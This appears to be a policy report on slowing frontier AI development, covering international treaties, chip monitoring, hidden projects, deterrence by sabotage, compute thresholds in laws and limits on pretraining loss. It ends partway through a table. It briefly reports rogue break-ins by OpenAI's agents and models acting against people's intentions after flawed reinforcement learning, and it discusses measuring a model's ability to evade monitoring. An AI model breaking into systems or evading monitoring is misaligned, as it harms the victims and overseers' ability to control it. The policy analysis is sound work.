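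A slowdown is thus much better suited to loss of control than to hacking or biological weapons.

### Objections

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which would like the government to impose on everyone the practices it already follows. Karpf is especially critical of the embedded evaluators. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose severe fines, whereas the evaluators are at Anthropic by invitation. They earn a fraction of what its staff earn, and Karpf expects that they will sooner or later apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

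METR's work at Anthropic partly supports this criticism, because the public had no way to overrule the company's redactions. But METR did publish the awkward conclusion that Anthropic had doubled its pace. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that finding alongside Amodei's own calls to slow down. Amodei's November plan would make evaluators a legal requirement, which answers Karpf's point about government force. It would still matter a great deal who pays the evaluators and whether they may later work for the company.

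Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The worry is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could also protect the leaders from competition, but several details of the plan count against the charge. A company that wanted protection would ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both the override and the shield, in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Rules that apply only at the frontier would also exempt most smaller companies. They could still hurt a newcomer that was about to catch up, so legislators would have to watch how the thresholds are set.

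Mowshowitz supports pacing but objects to the strategy behind Amodei's version. Anthropic tries to set an example of safe development that others will copy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Amodei admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one for safety and one for superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. Since Amodei concedes that a company can also set an example from second place, the strategy is a weak reason for Anthropic to keep advancing the frontier. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. An enforced limit on all developers would resolve this dispute better than trusting one company's record, and both Amodei and Mowshowitz want such a limit.

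Bauschard questions the idea of a lead. A country can be ahead in hacking and behind in robotics, and a model that is a month newer does not win a war without factories, energy and trained soldiers. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which advantage matters, how large it has to be and how long it lasts. These are fair questions about the lead arithmetic, which reduces everything to one number of months. But if a small lead in models has little military value, the leaders can accept losing more of it, so the objection supports a longer slowdown.

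Bauschard also warns that a large American lead could provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to human-level AI might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American development before the companies succeeded. A slowdown among American labs would give China less reason to act quickly, but only if China could see that the slowdown was real. Inspectors chosen by the American labs may not convince a rival government.

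## Agreements between states and the problem of smaller projects

A treaty between states could bind developers in China as well as in the United States, and each government could choose its own inspectors. But a pause works only if projects outside the agreement, or hidden from it, cannot reach the forbidden level of AI using unmonitored computers. This condition gets harder to meet every year because the cost of training keeps falling.

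### What the proposals would restrict

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants the world to put off superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor runs above 10^22, and prohibit research on better algorithms for general AI. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Members could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence anyway and, if those failed, disrupt the project by other means.

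Scher and colleagues want the treaty to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

"Plan A", which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let AI keep advancing under joint control. The United States and China would control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them into data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect. They would gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, stopping in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant people. They would then use AI systems at that level to work on safety for some years before anyone built superintelligence.

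Other campaigners want a hardware moratorium, a halt to the production and sale of new AI chips for data centres. Only a few factories can make such chips, and they depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A chip factory is also far harder to hide than a training run. But a moratorium would not affect the millions of chips already in use, and it would not help inspectors find out how they are used.

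### How many chips inspectors have to watch

The number of chips a training run needs is the number of operations, C, divided by what one chip can do in the time available:

N = C / (r × t)

An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips. If better algorithms make training six times as efficient, the same result needs about 4,800 chips.

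The table shows how many chips it would take in later years to match what 10^26 operations can produce today. Ho and colleagues estimated the sixfold rate, and Scher and colleagues use the threefold one. The prices are based on the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip.

| Years from now | Chips at sixfold yearly progress | Price of those chips | Chips at threefold yearly progress |
|---|---|---|---|
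| 0 | 29,000 | $900 million | 29,000 |
| 1 | 4,800 | $150 million | 9,600 |
| 2 | 800 | $25 million | 3,200 |
| 3 | 130 | $4 million | 1,100 |
| 4 | 22 | $0.7 million | 360 |

At the sixfold rate, a group of 16 chips, which MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored, could do the job after a little over four years. At the threefold rate, it would take almost seven years.

The number of places where a forbidden run could happen grows accordingly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027. That implies about 40 million at the end of 2026, enough for some 1,400 groups of 29,000 chips or 8,300 groups of 4,800. The largest data centres hold many such groups, so inspectors would have fewer buildings to visit than there are groups, but they would have to know what each group was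 doing.

About 18% of the world's AI computing capacity is outside the United States and China. On the same forecast, that is roughly seven million chips, or 250 groups of 29,000. If a year of progress cuts the number of chips each group needs sixfold, the same chips would make up about 1,500 groups of 4,800. An agreement between the two governments would then depend on inspections or chip controls in every country with a medium-sized data centre.

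Followers already work at this smaller scale. Epoch AI estimates that open models such as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 needed the equivalent of only 1,200 to 1,700 H100s for 100 days. A limit of 10^26 operations would not have affected any of them. MIRI's limit of 10^24 would have stopped them all, but after a year in which training became six times more efficient, a legal run could produce a model about as good.

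### Limits on research

For this reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as compute. Besides steady progress, a single discovery could make a treaty's compute limit far too high with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need much less compute from the start. If progress continued long enough, home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible.

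They expect that inspectors could enforce the research ban through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That estimate dates from 2025 and counts only people. AI systems now do much of the research at Anthropic, and a small team with a capable open-weight model might make progress without hiring anyone on an inspector's list. Small experiments would also run on 16 unmonitored chips. So the ban would probably stop large research programmes much more reliably than small ones.

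Plan A would slow algorithmic progress too, but expand computing power. Plan A argues that new methods leak to hidden projects and chips do not, so progress through more chips favours the projects that auditors can see. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a co-author of the plan, describes an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that the extra chips would be "dry tinder", because a government could quickly use them for dangerous research if the agreement collapsed.

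In the discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, one contributor suggests the opposite approach, which is to severely restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. The contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, five years of progress would offset a 243-fold cut in compute. The estimate is plausible only if having fewer chips also makes researchers much slower to find new methods.

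People also disagree about whether AI research should be secret. Plan A would make it public so that everyone can see which methods look dangerous. One commenter would instead make it a serious crime to spread advanced methods beyond vetted researchers, and would place Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know of any extremely efficient method and could secretly run it. Secrecy would therefore keep the method from small projects without preventing either government from cheating the other.

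### Hidden projects

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, reports the plan's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records would lead to many of the others. By the plan's calculations, a state using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

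A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate that a well-run Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating. The median estimate was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of later detection. If those chips could work together efficiently, they would perform 10^26 operations in about two days.

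A hidden project of that size could easily build a model that matches one trained with 10^26 operations. Plan A's safety therefore depends on how long the project would take to get from that level to superintelligence. The post reports that members of the team had different intuitions about hidden projects and are still substantially uncertain, including about this timing.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls a breakdown of the agreement the bigger and more underrated risk. Astral Codex Ten points to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and to the arms reduction treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted decades but ended in 2026. Plan A therefore aims to solve the safety problems within a decade or two.

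The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan makes a breakdown likely because it has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a risky training method, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi gives way. The team behind the plan replied that their loosely structured version would still improve on the present situation, and invited a better design. The critic also objects that the plan would give governments physical access to nearly all AI use in readable form. This objection becomes more serious as training gets cheaper, because ever smaller groups of chips would need monitoring.

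### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations. The next day, a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argued that this was really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A allows research to be public on the assumption that auditors watch every cluster large enough to exploit it. If frontier models need fewer chips than the plan was designed for, unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous, or may be already.

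Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the largest may have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient. If so, matching it would still take 10^26 operations, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, replied with a more limited conclusion than backslashN's, that hidden projects are easier than Plan A assumed and so the pause cannot last as long.

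The second reply is more persuasive. Plan A already accounts for a hidden project with far more than 29,000 chips, so the disclosure does not reveal a kind of cheating that the plan overlooked. But it does suggest that more states and companies could run such a project, and that Plan A's figure of more than a decade is too optimistic. MIRI's treaty is less exposed to this problem because its ban starts at 10^24 operations. An agreement with a limit at or above 10^26 would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

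Dangerous models that already exist are a separate difficulty. Scher and colleagues warn that the world must stop before anyone trains a system that can cause a catastrophe, because governments would afterwards have to control the use of AI as well as training. Governments already partly face this problem with hacking, because the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are public. MIRI's 16-chip rule would help somewhat, since the model's weights take up 2.8 terabytes and 16 H100s have only about 1.3 terabytes of memory. But users can compress a model, and smaller models will eventually be just as capable.

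### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that states would keep a promise to pause. Militaries want many of the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. This is a good objection to a voluntary moratorium, but a weaker one to MIRI's treaty and Plan A, which both include inspections.

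Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence modelled on the nuclear standoff. Suppose one state tries to build superintelligence first. If it loses control of the system, its rivals are in danger, and if it keeps control, it may dominate them. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project in either case. Knowing this, no state makes the attempt. The possible responses form a ladder:

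- spying on the developer's staff and communications
- covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could hardly protect itself by building data centres underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and a rival could interfere throughout. They also want data centres far from cities and some form of inspection, so that nobody bombs a site that only serves ordinary customers.

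This kind of deterrence suits a world with a few huge projects. A rival can find and threaten a data centre the size of a small town, but a site with 4,800 chips looks like an ordinary commercial building, and the rival would have to find it among thousands of others before threatening it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that terrorists and other rogue actors are harder to deter, and propose instead to keep AI chips, model weights and dangerous services out of their hands. Once a model's weights are public, only the chip controls could still make a difference.

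Even large states would find it hard to tell when to carry out such a threat. Plan A includes a similar one, "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's AI chips but would lose its own. The critic of *AI 2040* points out that nuclear deterrence relies on radar stations that can detect a launch. With AI, governments would have to rely on the judgement of experts, who often disagree. A government could attack over a false alarm, hesitate over a real one, or use the threat in an unrelated dispute.

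### Sharing benefits in return for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Alliances explain part of this, but the preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) argues that the offer of civilian help also mattered, for example to Egypt and Ukraine.

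In one model, two states build up knowledge as they race towards very powerful AI. Some discoveries turn out to harm both. The leader can offer to share part of its research if the other state gives up the most dangerous kind.

In the model, sharing knowledge can work where money does not. If the leader makes regular payments, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the follower can no longer compete. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the follower can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its promise. The bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

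But when the prize for winning is large, the gap between the two must sometimes be neither too small nor too large. The critic of *AI 2040* doubts that China thinks it is far enough behind to need such a deal. He puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. Plan A agrees that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up or did not consider a lead of a few months dangerous, but adds that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

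Current American policy also differs from a bargain of this kind. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The United States could later trade the controls for Chinese restraint, but while they remain, they withhold the technology that a nuclear-style bargain would share.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, and both are physical goods that inspectors can count. But the nuclear analogy fails in several other ways. Unlike a bomb, a given AI capability gets cheaper to build every year, as Toner pointed out, and a model can be copied over the internet. Fuel for a power reactor is also not enriched enough for a weapon, whereas a model that finds flaws for defenders can find the same flaws for attackers. A leader that wants to share AI safely would therefore do better to offer access through its own servers than to hand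 over the weights. Plan A would similarly give other countries access to the AI systems, along with data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, in return for following the rules.

The number of parties to an agreement matters most when it has to cover smaller projects. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. A treaty against superintelligence might not survive a single exception, because one uncontrolled system could endanger everyone. Its members would also have to restrain companies and private groups that have signed nothing. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes to start with the chips, first through a registry with a unique number for each advanced chip, then through records of every change of owner with random audits, and later through monitoring features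 built into the hardware. A registry would make large purchases much harder to hide, but it would gradually become less useful as the number of chips needed to build a dangerous system fell.

### What the United States and China have agreed

No government has adopted any of these plans. In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments both announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

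The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement remains oral, and neither government included it in a written statement after the talks. Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither has explained how it will work. It is unclear, for instance, what counts as a major action or how one side could check the other's weapons.

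BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but gives no details. A pause looks distant in any case. At the same meeting Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

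Neither the incident channel nor the military understanding limits training, provides for counting chips or applies to developers outside the two countries. The channel could still help when smaller actors cause incidents. If a criminal group used an open-weight model to attack a power grid, the victim's government might suspect the other state, and a quick exchange of information could prevent retaliation against the wrong party. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

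## Rules triggered by training compute

Several governments have passed laws that apply once a developer trains a model with more than a set number of operations, though no treaty limits AI training yet. A developer knows roughly how many operations a run will take before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips, but nobody knows in advance what the finished model will be able to do. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers use training compute mainly because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models early.

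California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires officials who review the law's definitions to consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

A high threshold also exempts almost everyone. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes Congressman Scott Franklin, who praised a federal bill for covering only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models and sparing startups. That scope reflects the few-projects assumption.

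### What the laws require

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
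| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; larger developers also need a framework and audits | Bill in House committees |

The European threshold only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than expected for its training compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable. It can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

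SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the National Law Review. Illinois has since joined California and New York in passing a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates three tiers of developer:

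- Any company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.
- For a very large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. It must also let a licensed outside organisation assess how well it controls catastrophic risks.

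The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. It welcomes the lack of a revenue requirement in the lowest tier, because an earlier draft would have let a rich laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any duties. Under the final text, a laboratory that spends $5 billion but earns nothing would have to file reports, but it still would not need a framework or an audit.

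A law can apply to the right company but not cover the incident that matters. California's SB 53 did not cover the July break-ins by OpenAI's agents (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

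### How a fixed threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated because more models cross it as budgets grow and chips get cheaper. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that SB 53 could gradually cover many more developers for this reason. Suppose a follower trains its models with 5 × 10^24 operations today, about as many as Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek-V3.2 took, and doubles its compute every nine months. It would reach the European threshold after nine months and the American one after a little over three years.

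Second, a given dangerous capability sinks below the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If a capability takes F operations today and efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, then after t years it takes:

F(t) = F / a^t

| Years from now | Operations needed at sixfold yearly growth | At threefold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
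| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today falls below the European threshold after about 15 months. At a threefold rate, it takes just over two years.

Each year, the follower's compute grows about 2.5-fold and the compute needed for the dangerous capability falls sixfold, so the follower gains the capability after about 13 months, at 1.4 × 10^25 operations. It is then above the European threshold but does not reach the American threshold for another two years.

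Moving the threshold fixes only one of these problems. If regulators raise it, they keep the number of covered companies small but stop tracking older dangers. If they lower it sixfold every year to track one capability, they soon cover ordinary companies and universities.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. It also directs them to account for more efficient algorithms and to cover the models that present catastrophic risk. If better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous, officials would need a lower threshold to follow those instructions, but only Congress could set one. California legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations (California Assembly), the first due by 1 January 2027, according to the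 State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### Frontier models below the threshold

By December 2026 the American threshold was already too high to cover many of the leading developers' models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that some of those models had advanced the frontier and that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. backslashN, citing a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, noted that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results.

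Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, so its developer does not have to publish a transparency report for it, even if it is the best model in the world. Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, since its largest models may well exceed the threshold. But under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's safety framework would have to cover only its frontier models, so most 2026 Claude models would be exempt from that requirement too.

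The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can easily verify training compute. A developer can measure its own training compute accurately, but outsiders who had tried to estimate Anthropic's were mostly wrong. A regulator would need the company's records, or an auditor with access to them.

In October, David Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. He argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He later put leading models at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). But most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks is right that a fixed threshold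 of 10^25 would cover more and more companies. However, a threshold of 10^26 would exempt many of the models the law is meant for, and a spending requirement like the FRONTIER Act's could protect startups without raising the threshold.

### What training compute leaves out

Distillation lets a follower benefit from a stronger model's training without counting that compute towards its own total. If a leader uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model and a follower uses 10^25 to copy much of its ability, the follower reports only 10^25. A recital in the EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but generating the data takes far less compute than training the model that produces it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5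 million. Such a rule would cover some followers, but regulators would have to prove where the training data came from.

The FRONTIER Act adds the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to those of the original run, including when a developer starts from an existing model. On paper, this makes it harder to avoid the rules by relying on reinforcement learning. But the total counts all operations equally, even though those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may add much more ability than the same number used for ordinary training.

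The operations used to run a finished model don't count toward the threshold. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Defending Compute Thresholds* treats heavy use of compute at this stage as a possible loophole and warns that its value relative to training compute could vary by task. If running a model with ten times as much compute improved its performance on some hacking task as much as training it with ten times as much would, a model trained with 10^25 operations could match one trained with 10^26 on that task. The person who made it dangerous would then be a customer with a large budget, whom the law doesn't cover.

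### A first filter or the wrong measure

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the thresholds as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Training compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities, developers can measure it early, and only a few companies can afford very large amounts of it. They say regulators should then examine those models more directly, for example by testing their capabilities, before deciding what precautions the models need. Heim and Koessler don't want the amount of compute alone to determine the precautions, and they expect thresholds to need updating.

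The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and better data or more compute when the model is used can improve it without a larger training run. Hooker concluded that fixed thresholds, as governments were using them, would probably fail to reduce risk. If governments kept using compute, she wanted them to adjust the threshold as the distribution of new models changed and to add a broader index of risk.

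Both reject compute as a measure of danger in itself, but they disagree about how often the filter misses a dangerous model. If the filter wrongly selects a harmless model, its developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork and testing, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody is required to test that model. In 2024, when frontier models were close to the thresholds and followers were well behind, misses seemed a minor problem. Kaplan's disclosure and the progress of open-weight models since then support Hooker on fixed thresholds, though they don't show that compute is useless for finding the leaders.

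Governments can also adapt a threshold to a particular danger. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but lowered it to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold can catch a small specialised model that the general one would miss, but it doesn't cover a general model that has learned biology among other subjects.

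### Tests, companies and moving thresholds

Capability tests measure the danger itself. A model that can break into a hardened network would trigger a duty whether its developer used 10^24 or 10^27 operations to train it. But the result comes only after training, and it depends on how hard the testers try. A model may also improve later when someone gives it better tools. Testing every model fully would be expensive, so regulators would still need a way to choose which ones to test, such as a short screening test followed by a full one for models that do well. Open-weight models have to be tested before their weights are published.

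Rules could instead apply to whole companies. A company that spends $10 billion on AI has to record that spending in its accounts, and it can't escape the rules by splitting its work into smaller training runs. Such rules could also cover models used only inside the company, where loss of control during automated research would probably begin. The FRONTIER Act requires a company's framework to address internal use, but it covers a company only if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. A purely company-based rule would drop that condition and cover everything a large developer builds, but it would miss a small follower, or a criminal group that adapts somebody else's model.

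A third option is a threshold relative to the frontier, for example one-tenth of the largest known training run. It would continue to cover the leading developers however fast their training runs grow, but older dangerous capabilities would fall below it sooner than below a fixed threshold. Suppose the largest run takes 10^26 operations today and doubles every nine months, while efficiency grows sixfold a year. The compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below the moving threshold in about ten months, compared with 15 months for a threshold fixed at 10^25. Regulators would also have to know the size of the largest run. If they relied on public estimates as inflated as those for Claude, they would set the threshold too high.

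Heim and Koessler consider effective compute as another measure. It adjusts for better algorithms, so a run of 1.7 × 10^25 operations next year would count the same as one of 10^26 today. In principle, this stops models with the same capabilities from falling below the threshold as algorithms improve. But someone has to estimate how efficient each developer's secret methods are, and estimates for the whole field already differ by a factor of two or more.

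### A limit on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that doesn't require estimating efficiency. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to that loss. A loss of 0.90 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, as if the model were choosing among that many equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.70 gives about 2.0.

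In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training, and argued that progress in prediction underlies most progress in AI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would have taken nine years at the earlier pace but takes less than sixteen months at the new one.

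Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be developing a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

A limit based on loss has an advantage over one based on compute because it still applies if a developer finds a method that reaches the same loss with only a sixth of the operations. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered loss a better basis for pacing than compute alone, although he was unsure whether it was the right one.

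Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. The first is that loss misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning, as these figures for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal capability index show:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models rose from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with almost no change in loss.

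Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

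Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could game a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z could be very capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from honest changes in method. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, so capabilities could jump if a company broke the agreement or someone stole the methods.

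Larsen and colleagues still support the limit on its own, because it would gain some time and developers could add limits on later training once they had a common standard. This is a fair answer to Kaplan's first objection, since an incomplete limit can be useful. It is a weaker answer to the third, because a limit that shifts effort to a more dangerous kind of training could do harm before anyone extends it. Larsen and colleagues themselves think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

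A more practical problem is that loss per token is not directly comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If one developer splits the same text into 30% more tokens, a loss of 0.90 becomes 0.69, even though the model is no better at predicting the text. That would place the model in the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could prepare such a set fairly easily.

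Kaplan would add three measures to loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise gives the share of development work done by AI and the quality of monitoring at least as much weight as the usual performance measures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish figures on the share of its development work done by AI, its oversight of AI agents, and its use of compute. These measures suit the danger of losing control at a leading company, but they are of little use for assessing a follower whose model is good at hacking but contributes nothing new to AI research.

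### Finding leaders and finding holders

Two imaginary developers illustrate how the triggers differ. The leader trains the world's most capable model with 8 × 10^25 operations and spends over $10 billion a year. The follower spends $100 million a year, distils part of its model's ability from a leader's model, and uses 8 × 10^24 operations to match last year's best models at hacking. The largest training run anywhere has taken 5 × 10^26 operations.

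| Trigger | Leader | Follower |
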